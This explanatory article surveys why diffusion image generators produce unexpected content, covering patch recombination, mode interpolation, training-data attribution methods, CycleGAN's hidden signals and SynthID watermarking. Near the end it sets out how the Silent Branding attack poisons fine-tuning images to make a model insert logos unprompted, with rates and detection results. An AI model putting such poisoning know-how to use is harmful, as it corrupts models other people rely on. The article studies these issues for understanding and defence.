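Most widely used generators have attention, which lets every part of a picture draw on every other part and so breaks the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a public U-Net that has attention layers and was trained on small photographs. The median $r^2$ over 100 pictures fell to 0.77. A perfect denoiser that can only return training images scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so the formula was still the better predictor of the network's output. In many cases the network's picture looked like a coherent object cut out of the formula's mosaic.

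*Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) tested what attention adds to a convolutional network. The training pictures had 4 × 4 pixels, divided into four blocks, and followed a rule about which colors go together. If red appeared with green in one block, it could not appear with yellow in another. Pictures made by combining blocks at random followed the rule 5% of the time. The convolutional network's pictures followed it 11% of the time, and adding one attention layer raised this to 64%. Attention can therefore make distant parts of a picture agree, which they fail to do in a picture of a top with three sleeves. Even with attention, though, more than a third of these tiny pictures broke the rule.

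*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the formula to diffusion models that build a picture from discrete tokens. The extended formula compares patches by counting the tokens that differ. The paper leaves attention for later work.

Text prompts are a larger gap, because Kamb and Ganguli's formula has no term for words. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) extends the idea of locality to models that take instructions, and argues that a network with a local structure can combine instructions that never occurred together in training. This could help explain how a model draws two familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement, but not why the words "old photograph" would make a face appear in a kitchen window.

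### Pictures between two groups of data

A network can also fail to learn the perfect solution because it is too steep. In the two-number example, the S-shaped curve becomes an almost vertical step as the noise disappears, and a neural network tends to learn a gentler slope.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million numbers with it. Some landed between the clusters, where there was no training data and the true probability was practically zero.

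The arithmetic is easy to follow for the clusters at 1 and 2, if we treat each as a single point and leave out the scaling by $\alpha_t$. The perfect estimate is then

$$\hat z_0 = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_t - 1.5)/\sigma_t^2}}$$

With noise of size 0.1, the estimate is 1.007 for a noisy value of 1.45 and 1.993 for 1.55, so it jumps from one cluster to the other within a tenth of a unit. If a network's estimate instead rose evenly from 1 to 2 as the noisy value went from 1.3 to 1.7, it would be 1.375 at 1.45. With only a few steps left, the noisy value might never reach 1, and the model would return a number that belongs to neither cluster.

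Aithal and colleagues then ran the same sampling process with the exact function in place of the learned one, and the numbers in between disappeared. This is good evidence that the smoothing causes them. The in-between numbers also became rarer when the researchers used more training data, used more denoising steps, or widened the gap by moving the third cluster from 3 to 4.

*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) varied the smoothness of the learned function in a similar one-dimensional test. A stronger penalty on large weights made the function smoother and produced more impossible numbers, and so did a smaller training set. A training method that made the function sharper produced fewer of them.

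Aithal and colleagues made black-and-white training images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a 50% chance. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did.

They explain the repeated shapes by interpolation inside the network. In a two-dimensional map of activations from the middle of the U-Net, pictures with two squares lay between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with one at the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with numbers, because such maps distort distances and the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the second square went away. According to the patch theory, two distant regions each turn into a square because each is predicted without using the other. Varying how much of the surrounding image can affect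 each prediction in the late steps, with the smoothness held fixed, would help to separate the two explanations.

The same uncertainty applies to hands. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands in plain view against a white background, and it still drew some with missing or additional fingers. Such errors therefore can't be due only to web photographs in which something hides part of the hand, which is a common explanation. The result is consistent with interpolation between hands in different positions, but also with a network that draws each finger without tracking the total.

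Whatever causes the errors, the denoiser's estimate of the finished picture keeps changing during generation when the picture is impossible, but settles down when it is normal. A filter based on this difference removed 95% of the images with repeated shapes and kept 95% of the others. On about 130 pictures of hands, it removed 80% of the malformed hands and kept 81% of the normal ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 hand pictures were malformed, the filter would remove 40 of them along with about 180 normal ones.

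Making every function as steep as possible wouldn't be a good remedy either, because a perfectly steep function only copies the training data. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolation is useful, because people want combinations of attributes that aren't in the training data. An astronaut on a horse and a hand with seven fingers may both depend on the network's failure to keep groups of pictures apart.

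### Two models with no photographs in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of photographs from the same celebrity collection, with no images in common, then had both generate pictures from the same noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network reproduced its own training images. With 1,000, the pictures resembled a training image but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled photographs in either set.

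This result makes it harder to blame a strange picture on one photograph. The second network drew the face without having seen any image from the first set, so no particular photograph in that set was necessary for it. The training data as a whole still mattered, because both sets came from the same collection. The same celebrity could also have appeared in both sets, because the photographs were not necessarily split by person.

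Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trace much of the agreement to very simple statistics. Consider the best denoiser that may only multiply and add. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ in the training data, and again without the scaling, its estimate is

$$\hat z_0 = \mu + \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(z - \mu)$$

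With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the denoiser keeps 90% of a deviation from the mean if $v = 9$, but only 9% if $v = 0.1$. For whole pictures, the formula uses only the means, variances and covariances of the pixels in the training set. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same means and covariances, so they give nearly the same denoiser.

Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. From the same noise, all four networks and the simple formula produced similar pictures. When the researchers divided the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the networks' pictures were much less alike. This intervention makes the explanation convincing but incomplete. Pictures closer to the formula's were only slightly more consistent between the two sets (a correlation of 0.24), so a lot of the variation has other causes.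 The researchers' mathematics also implies that separately trained models need more data to produce matching fine details than matching broad shapes.

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) tests how a generator's pictures change when one image, person or artist is removed from its training data. Dai and Gifford built each generator from several diffusion models trained on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an artist, they switched off every model trained on that artist's work. The more images the generator was trained on, the less any single removal changed its pictures. In one case, the training image closest to a generated picture was an 18th-century landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's paintings left the picture largely unchanged.

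Averaging several models might itself reduce the influence of a single image. To check this, Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time. They found the same trend, though only for training sets of between 256 and 1,024 images. They warn that a model trained on a very large dataset can still produce a picture that depends on one training image, as the copies from Stable Diffusion show.

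The number of training images relevant to a picture probably matters, rather than the total. Stable Diffusion's training set was enormous, but presumably few of its images showed Ann Graham Lotz. When a prompt names a rare subject, a model trained on a huge collection may behave like Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks trained on 100 photographs.

### From extra fingers to a violent scene

These theories explain malformed hands and clothes fairly well, at least in small models. Both a narrow view and a smoothed function would produce such pictures, in which each part looks normal but the combination is impossible. The man with a fish's head might be a similar case, since the skin and scales only have to join convincingly at the neck. But a model can also draw him because a prompt describes him, and nobody has tested the patch theory on a system like ChatGPT.

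A coherent picture of violence is different because nothing in it is impossible. The figures may have the right number of limbs, so there is no particular reason to expect the filter for unstable estimates to catch it. The picture is disturbing because of its subject. These theories deal with how a model assembles a picture from given noise and training data, and they don't explain why a request to restore a missing photograph would make a violent subject more likely.

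They do bear on Nightingale's suspicion that the violence he saw came from real images. For a common subject such as a car crash, probably no single photograph was necessary. For a rare scene with a few dozen training images, one photograph could have had a large influence.

Repeating the two-dataset experiment on a text-to-image model would show how widely this holds. Researchers could divide a large captioned collection in two, keeping all photographs of the same person or event on one side, and train a separate copy of the same model on each half. They would then give both models several hundred prompts, some of them violent, using the same seeds and covering subjects with anywhere from ten to a million training images. Where both models produce nearly the same scene, no single photograph in either half was necessary for it. Where the scenes differ, a single photograph may have mattered,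 but so may chance differences between the halves. To find out, the researchers would have to retrain without the suspected photograph.

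## Tracing a picture back to the training images that shaped it

Researchers define training data attribution by what would change if a model were retrained without a particular image. That image influenced a generated picture if the retrained model would have produced something different from the same prompt and seed, and a larger difference means a larger influence.

Nobody can compute exactly how much each image in a whole training set shaped a picture, because that would mean retraining the model without each image in turn. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 50,000 photographs, each only 32 pixels wide. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining a small model on it with each of its ten classes left out in turn took about 207 hours, or roughly 20 hours per model. At that rate, leaving out each photograph in turn would take more than a century, and Stable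 Diffusion's training set was over three thousand times larger than CIFAR-10.

### Estimates from gradients and from unlearning

One way to avoid retraining is to compare gradients. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how much a model's output would change if that parameter increased slightly. If the gradients for a training image and a generated picture are large for the same parameters, training on that image probably adjusted parameters that matter for the picture.

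A plain comparison of gradients gives too much weight to parameters that thousands of other images also constrain, because removing one image would hardly change them. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the curvature, which measures how firmly the whole training set fixes each parameter. Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 10 and 1, and the generated picture's gradient is (1, 1). Image A has the gradient (2, 0) and image B has (0, 1). The plain comparison gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.2 and leaves B's at 1, so B ranks first.

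Unlearning methods turn the question around. They make the model forget the generated picture, then check which training images it has become worse at denoising. For their method MUCS, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, copy the model and continue training it on ordinary data while pushing up its error on the generated picture. They stop when that error is close to an untrained network's. If a training image's error was $L_1$ before and $L_2$ after, its score is

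$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{L_2 + L_1}$$

averaged over 100 combinations of noise level and noise pattern. The division matters because an increase of 0.1 means more for an image whose error was 0.1 than for one whose error was 0.5. MUCS also uses the same noise for every measurement. Without this, its accuracy on one dataset fell by 19%, because the error depends heavily on the noise.

Making a model forget a picture may worsen its ability to reproduce a training image, even if removing that image from the training data would not have changed the picture. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't establish that a training image influenced the picture. They rely on earlier experiments in which the two effects were correlated.

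### From a missing image to a similarity score

Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy (TID), a gradient method from September 2026, shows how much approximation it takes to get from the definition to a usable number. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier methods estimate how the training loss would change, which can happen without the generated picture changing. TID instead starts from the "score", the direction in which the denoiser steers a noisy picture.

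Take a generated picture, add noise of size $\sigma$ to get $\hat x_\sigma$, and run two denoisers on it: $F$, trained on everything, and $F_{-i}$, retrained without training image $i$. The influence of image $i$ is their average squared disagreement,

$$\tau_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_\sigma \lVert F(\hat x_\sigma) - F_{-i}(\hat x_\sigma) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

where the average runs over noise levels and noise patterns, and $w_\sigma$ converts differences in output into differences in score.

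Computing $F_{-i}$ would require retraining, so TID assumes that removing one image changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$ and that the output changes in proportion. It estimates $\Delta\theta_i$ with one step of Newton's method, which uses slope and curvature to estimate where a function has its minimum:

$$\Delta\theta_i \approx -\frac{r_i}{1-h_i}\, G^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$, $G$ is the curvature, $r_i$ is the model's error on the image, and $h_i$ measures how strongly that one image determines the fit. To keep the gradients manageable, TID adds up all the numbers in the denoiser's output and takes the gradient of the sum. Liu and colleagues also drop the fraction, since including it changed accuracy by only 0.3%. Substituting the rest into the definition gives

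$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, w_\sigma \left(\hat g^\top G^{-1} g_i\right)^2 \right]$$

where $\hat g$ is the generated picture's gradient.

For a denoiser with 100 million parameters, $G$ would have $10^{16}$ entries. TID therefore treats each layer $l$ separately and splits its gradient into two parts: the numbers that enter the layer, $a_l$, and the gradient at the layer's output, $b_l$. The final score is

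$$\tau_i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_l \left(\hat a_l^\top A_l^{-1} a_{l,i}\right)\left(\hat b_l^\top B_l^{-1} b_{l,i}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where $A_l$ and $B_l$ describe how these vectors vary across the training data. A training image scores high if its vectors resemble the generated picture's in many layers.

TID scales every vector to length 1 before comparing and drops the weight $w_\sigma$. When Liu and colleagues restored the original lengths, the method became 6% less accurate at finding influential images. Scaling therefore improves the ranking, but it departs further from the derivation, and the score no longer estimates how much the picture would change. Squaring also removes the sign, so an image that moved the denoiser toward the picture can get the same score as one that moved it away.

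TID has to process the whole training set again for every query, so Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to imitate its rankings. TIDE condenses the denoiser's activations on a noisy image into a vector of 768 numbers. Two images get a high score if their vectors point in similar directions. The training rewards TIDE mainly for getting the top of the ranking right. Once TIDE has stored a vector for every training image, attributing a new picture takes milliseconds, less time than generating it.

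### The retraining test

Liu and colleagues evaluated both methods with a test from Serrà and colleagues. They trained a model, generated 20 pictures, and used each method to select the 2% of training images it ranked most influential for each picture. They removed all the selected images together, retrained from scratch, and generated the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise. For a control model, they removed the same number of images per picture, chosen at random.

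The result is the probability that a picture from the method's model resembles its original less than a picture from the control model does. A value of 0.5 means the method does no better than random removal, and 1 means it always does better. The table averages over four similarity measures and six runs. ArtBench-10 contains about 50,000 artworks and MS-COCO about 118,000 captioned photographs, both at 64 pixels. DAS is an earlier gradient method.

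| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

TID clearly outperforms CLIP's measure of visual similarity. Its lead over MUCS on two datasets is less certain, because the standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.03. On CIFAR-10, TIDE scored higher than the method it imitates, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

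The control removed about 33% of the data, slightly more than any method did, so the methods' better results don't come from deleting more. But each method removed the images it had selected for all 20 pictures together, so some of the change in any one picture may come from images selected for the other 19.

Looking at the selected images is a poor substitute for retraining. For a generated skateboarding scene, every method ranked skateboarding photographs highest, even the methods that did badly in the test. Serrà and colleagues found in their own experiments that the top selections of two methods almost never overlapped by more than 35%, so two lists of mostly different images can both look convincing.

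### When removing the top ten changes nothing

An attribution method can rank images correctly and still give a misleading impression of how much each one mattered. Suppose that one pixel in a generated street scene is a weighted average of the same pixel in 5,000 training photographs, with brightness running from 0 to 1. In 2,000 of the photographs there is snow, with a brightness of 0.9. In the other 3,000 there is asphalt, with a brightness of 0.4. The snowy photographs have 40% of the total weight, so the pixel's brightness is

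$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.60$$

The ten most influential photographs all show snow, and each has a weight of 0.0004, twice the average. Together they have 0.4% of the weight. Without them the brightness is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.004 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.004} \approx 0.5988$$

An ordinary screen shows 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart, so this change is less than a third of one level and nobody would see it, even though the method picked the right ten photographs. Removing all 2,000 snowy photographs lowers the brightness to 0.40, a change of about 50 levels.

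Experiments show a similar pattern in real networks, although these don't average pixels so neatly. Serrà and colleagues removed 40% of the training data at random, retrained, and got very similar pictures from the same seeds. In the street example, random removal would leave the ratio of snow to asphalt almost unchanged.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, removed the images selected for one picture at a time, which avoids losing images selected for other pictures. Their model had about 100,000 training images. They used an improved version of their 2024 method, Attribution by Unlearning.

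| Images removed | Similarity after random removal | Similarity after removing the most influential |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.785 | 0.580 |

The figures are CLIP similarities between the original and regenerated pictures. Removing 500 random images causes about three quarters of the drop from a perfect 1 that removing the method's 500 selected images causes, so most of the drop doesn't depend on which images the method selected. The selection makes a much larger difference when 4,000 images are removed.

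### Influence of a whole group

The street example also shows why adding up the effects of single images fails. Removing one snowy photograph of weight $w$ lowers the brightness by about $0.3w$, which adds up to 0.12 over all 2,000, but removing them together lowers it by 0.20. The first photographs removed have little effect because the remaining ones still supply the snow.

Murata and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of a whole group of training images directly. Their method, GUDA, makes a finished model unlearn a class or an artistic style and measures how much less probable the generated picture becomes. Unlike MUCS, which unlearns the generated picture, GUDA unlearns training images. On CIFAR-10, GUDA's most influential class matched the one found by retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 pictures, and GUDA took about 2 hours instead of 208. Adding up DAS's scores for single images gave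 a match for 71.6%, so GUDA was only slightly more accurate than DAS. CLIP similarity gave a match for 66.2%.

Artistic styles were harder to attribute. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, GUDA's choice of the most influential of 16 styles matched retraining's in 45.6% of cases, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity. But "retraining" here meant fine-tuning the published model on a collection of 60 styles with one left out. The experiment did not remove the model's original training data, from which Stable Diffusion may have learned something similar to the missing style. The result therefore measures only the influence of the pictures added in fine-tuning.

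In the same experiment, Attribution by Unlearning agreed with retraining only 4.7% of the time, slightly below chance. Serrà and colleagues also found the method close to chance on their three datasets, although it did well in its creators' tests. These tests used different models and settings, and Murata and colleagues applied the method to groups, which it was not designed for. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

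### Large models and secret data

This uncertainty matters most for large models, where the retraining test is too expensive to run. Wang and colleagues trained a fast approximation of their unlearning method, which cut the time per query from 2.28 hours to 18.7 milliseconds on the smaller model. When they built a version for Stable Diffusion 1.4, they could check only whether the approximation reproduced the slow method's rankings, not whether removing the top-ranked images from the training data would change the picture. To save time, they also used a CLIP search to select 100,000 candidates per picture from about 400 million images and ranked only those, so an influential image that the search missed could not appear in the results.

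The fast version also learns only the ranking of the training images by influence. Wang and colleagues point out that this discards how strong the influence is and whether it is concentrated in a few images or spread over many. That is the most important information for someone who suspects that a picture came from one photograph.

All of these methods need the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by comparing small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images, using weights from the theory of patch recombination. Their method can highlight the matching regions, but it gives the same result for every model trained on the same data, even when removing a training image would have affected two models differently.

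To evaluate the method, they trained models on 64 random halves of the data and checked whether its scores predicted how well each model fit a given picture. A perfect prediction would have a rank correlation of 100%. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 7%, compared with 11% for D-TRAK, a gradient method with full access to the model, and 2% for CLIP similarity. On a set of celebrity faces, the figures were 14%, 17% and 3%.

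For each method, Zhao and colleagues instead removed the 1,000 top-ranked images and retrained the model. Removing the images chosen by patch comparison changed the generated pictures more than removing D-TRAK's did when measured by pixel distance, but slightly less when measured by CLIP similarity. Which method is better therefore depends on how change is measured.

Patch comparison still needs the training images, and outsiders have no list of what the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini trained on. They could search public collections for similar pictures, but neither a match nor the lack of one would show whether the company had trained on such a picture.

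### Which part of the picture an image influenced

A single score also doesn't show what a training image contributed. For a watercolor of a dog, one training image may have supplied the dog and another the watercolor style. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these contributions by running the denoiser twice on the same noisy picture, with descriptions that differ in one respect, such as the style. The difference between the two sets of activations isolates the model's response to the style. The paper's method, CADT, tracks this difference over the denoising steps and searches for training images that produce a similar pattern.

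In one test, a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles generated red triangles, which were not in its training data. When CADT was used to trace the shape, 92% of its top ten training images were triangles. When it was used to trace the color, 94% were red. D-TRAK's top ten almost always had the right color, but only 1% had the right shape. CADT did much worse at tracing objects in paintings. For cats and dogs in five artistic styles, 89% of its top ten had the right style, but only 15% had the right animal.

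These percentages count retrieved images that show the right shape or style. Finding such images is easier than finding the ones that influenced the picture. A method could return ten triangles whose removal from the training set would not have changed the picture. Zhang and colleagues retrained a model on two artistic styles without CADT's top-ranked images, and it changed more than when they removed random images. But they acknowledge that their calculation of the effect of removing one image's activation pattern is not equivalent to retraining without that image.

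### What attribution could show about a violent picture

OpenAI could apply these methods to the violent pictures that ChatGPT produced when users asked it to restore a missing photograph. If removing one photograph from the training data changed the scene drastically, Nightingale's suspicion about real images would be largely right for that picture. The company could then check for a near-copy and would know whose photograph to remove. If the influence were spread over thousands of images, OpenAI would have to consider removing a whole category.

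Removing only some of a category's images might have little effect. Zhang and colleagues note that a model trained on less data can still learn a common concept if enough examples remain. If 50,000 training images show injuries, a model trained without the 10,000 highest-scoring ones could draw injuries just as well.

The usual retraining test also checks only whether the picture changes. If OpenAI removed the top-ranked images, retrained the model, and got a different violent scene from the same seed, the test would count that as a success, though a user would be no better off. OpenAI should instead measure how often the request leads to violence, over thousands of seeds, before and after removing the images.

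If the chat model had written an injury into the prompt, even a perfect list of influential training images would explain only how the image model learned to draw injuries. To find out whether the image model's training data linked the request to violence, OpenAI could take the exact prompt the image model received and compare the training images that influenced its violent results with those that influenced its harmless ones. If the violent results depended on a few hundred gory pictures with captions such as "damaged old photograph", those captions could explain why a request for a restoration led to gore. OpenAI could test this by correcting the captions, retraining a smaller model, and counting the violent pictures again.

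Attribution alone would not settle a legal claim by someone who recognized a relative in one of these scenes. Liu and colleagues warn that their scores do not establish copying or a right to compensation without independent evidence. A high score could mean only that the photograph ranked first among thousands that each had almost no effect.

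## Signals in a picture that viewers cannot see

Some unexpected content is in an image's pixels but people can't see it, unlike a violent scene or a copied portrait, where the problem is visible. The best-explained case comes from CycleGAN, a 2017 system that translated one kind of picture into another, such as aerial photographs into street maps and back.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is older than today's diffusion models and works differently. It trains two image-making networks together. Network $F$ turns a photograph $x$ into a map $F(x)$, and network $G$ turns a map into a photograph. The maps have to look real to a further network, which learns to tell them from genuine maps. A photograph also has to survive the round trip, so training penalizes the difference

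$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

and does the same for maps that go through $G$ first.

These two demands conflict. Suppose roofs come in eight colors, but genuine maps show them all in the same gray. $G$ needs three bits of information to restore the right color, and its only input is the map. If $F$ drew the roofs in color, the map would no longer look genuine. $F$ can satisfy both demands by encoding the color as a very faint pattern in the gray.

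Such a pattern can hold enough data for a small compressed photograph. A map of 256 × 256 pixels in three color channels contains 196,608 numbers. Raising or lowering each by one brightness level would store one bit per number, or about 24 kilobytes in total.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps and found that it hid details of the photographs in the maps it generated. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map looked plain gray at that spot, but $G$, the network that turns maps back into photographs, reproduced the dots exactly. The photograph was not in the training data, so $G$ could not have memorized it.

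When the researchers boosted the local contrast of a generated map, fine texture appeared throughout areas that had looked empty. A genuine map given the same treatment lacked this extra texture. The texture could still have been a harmless by-product, so they disturbed it and checked how the reconstructed photograph changed. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect. $G$, the network that reconstructs the photograph, therefore relied mostly on the fine pattern rather than on the streets and blocks that a person sees. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

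They also added a tree to a grass field in one photograph, at two different places, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the pattern for a tree depends on the rest of the picture. In another experiment, they made $G$ produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map by adjusting the map invisibly. The necessary adjustment shrank during training, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while $F$ learned to produce them.

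Few strange neural network outputs have such a clear explanation. The training objective fits on one line, and its conflicting requirements imply that information must be hidden somewhere. $G$ had also learned to read the hidden pattern, so the researchers had a decoder from the start and could test it by changing the pattern. A denoiser's objective also fits on one line, but it rewards only accurate prediction of the noise, and nothing in it would make a face in a kitchen window more likely than an empty pane.

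If the conflict causes the hiding, removing the conflict should stop it, but evidence for this is lacking. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel in which $F$ could store the missing details openly, and left this for later work. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), which used CycleGAN for microscope images of cell nuclei, instead filtered high frequencies out of the generated images to suppress the hidden signal. The filter also removes real fine detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei.

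### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a signal deliberately hidden in a picture so that software can later tell where the picture came from. Google's system, SynthID, had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*.

Like CycleGAN, SynthID uses two networks trained together. An encoder $f$ makes a slight change to a finished picture $x$, and a decoder $g$ judges whether a picture contains the mark. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, state the training problem as

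$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))), +1\big) + \ell\big(g(\tau(x)), -1\big)\right] \quad \text{with } d(x, f(x)) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, where +1 means "marked" and −1 means "unmarked". The condition on the right limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. Training applies a random edit $\tau$, such as cropping, rotation or compression, before passing the picture to the decoder. CycleGAN's training included no such edits, so it did not reward patterns that could survive being saved as a JPEG.

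The encoder adds the watermark to the finished picture and needs no knowledge of the generator, so no tool, however good, could find the watermark's source in the generator's components. Google can easily isolate the watermark by comparing the picture before and after encoding.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of the SynthID watermark that Google offers to partners. To check whether the watermark was visible, they showed people pictures with or without it and asked them to report visual flaws, collecting 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method. The SynthID version added the fewest flaws. They then watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of everyday edits. They set the decoder's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the most severe edits.

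| Edits applied to the picture | SynthID version | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Greatest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |

The figures are the shares of marked pictures that the decoder recognized. They cover ordinary edits, not deliberate attempts to remove or forge a watermark, which are harder to defend against. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive.

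Even a very low error rate can produce many errors across enough pictures. Suppose a decoder with the accuracy in the middle row checks a million pictures, 10,000 of which have the watermark. It correctly flags 9,998 of those and wrongly flags 990 of the others, so about one flag in eleven is wrong.

On May 19, 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to pictures from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also introduced a public checker, which looks for the watermark and for signed information attached to the file. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT drew the man with the head of a fish could upload the picture to the checker. A positive result would show that the picture came from an OpenAI tool, but not which request led to it or why the model drew a fish's head. If the checker finds nothing, the result is inconclusive, because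 the signals can be lost.

Watermarks have already helped settle real cases. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes fact-checkers found one in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. In October 2026, Google opened its detector to everyone. The detector also covers pictures from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

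Two weeks after the opening, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. Five false alarms would match the 0.1% rate if the detector had checked 5,000 genuine photographs, but would mean something was badly wrong if it had checked only 50. The people who posted the images might also not have known that someone else had edited them with an AI tool.

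Asking a chatbot about a watermark adds another source of error. Google's Gemini can check a picture for SynthID and report the result in a chat. When The Intercept (2026) asked it about an image posted by the White House, Gemini first answered that Google's AI tools had altered the image, but in a later test it answered that they had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini also gave contradictory answers about a single video file and seemed to mix up results within a chat. Users see only what the chat model writes about the SynthID decoder's result, so the decoder itself may have worked correctly each time. To find out, Google would have to compare the decoder's logs with the chatbot's answers.

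### Logos planted through training data

Someone with no access to an image generator can still influence what it draws by altering pictures that other people will train it on. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make a model add a company's logo to pictures whose prompts don't mention the logo.

The effect depends on what captions leave out. In a first experiment, Jang and colleagues trained SDXL further on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. Afterward the toy appeared in every picture they generated, including one for "a cozy campfire scene". Because the captions didn't link the toy to any word, the model apparently learned to include it in pictures generally.

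For the main experiments, they blended logos into 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney and a set of 78 tarot cards, leaving the captions unchanged. They trained SDXL on the altered pictures, then generated 100 pictures from new prompts for each model and counted the logos with detection software. The table shows averages over eight invented logos.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Midjourney set | Tarot set |
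|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

The effect also occurs outside U-Nets. FLUX, a diffusion transformer, produced the logo in 24% and 34% of generated pictures when all the training pictures contained it.

These rates depend on the detection software. People and GPT-4o each checked pictures in which the software had found a logo, and each agreed with it in 85% of cases. If the people were right about the other 15%, the 45% rate would fall to about 38%, not counting any logos the software missed.

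These results all come from extra training on small collections. They don't show that anyone could plant a logo this way in a model's original training, since a quarter of LAION-5B would be more than a billion pictures. But Jang and colleagues needed far fewer altered pictures when they tied the logo to one subject, backpacks. Altering 5% of the training pictures then made the logo appear in 48.5% of the test pictures. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts for landscapes could easily miss it.

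Inspecting training pictures one at a time doesn't work well for finding hidden logos. Jang and colleagues showed people 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 originals and warned them that some had been manipulated. People flagged few of the altered ones, although all 25 contained the same logo. They easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random places. GPT-4o rejected the carefully altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. The finished model's pictures also gave little evidence of the manipulation, since they matched their prompts about as well as those of a model trained on the originals.

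GPT-4o did better when it was shown several pictures at once and asked what they had in common. A logo on one backpack is unremarkable, but the same logo on a backpack, a mug and a shop window needs an explanation. Jang and colleagues give examples but don't report a detection rate, and they note that this approach takes a lot of computation.

The same idea works on a model whose training pictures are unavailable. An inspector could run the same prompts and seeds through the model before and after the extra training, generating several hundred pictures on unrelated subjects each time, and look for any object that keeps appearing only in the second set. The inspector wouldn't need to know in advance what the logo looked like. At the lowest rate in the table, 300 pictures would contain about 30 copies of it.

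Jang and colleagues did not look for the logo inside the model. An inspector who has found the logo in some pictures could search for the components responsible by swapping activations. As with memorized images, though, switching those components off might not remove the logo from the model.

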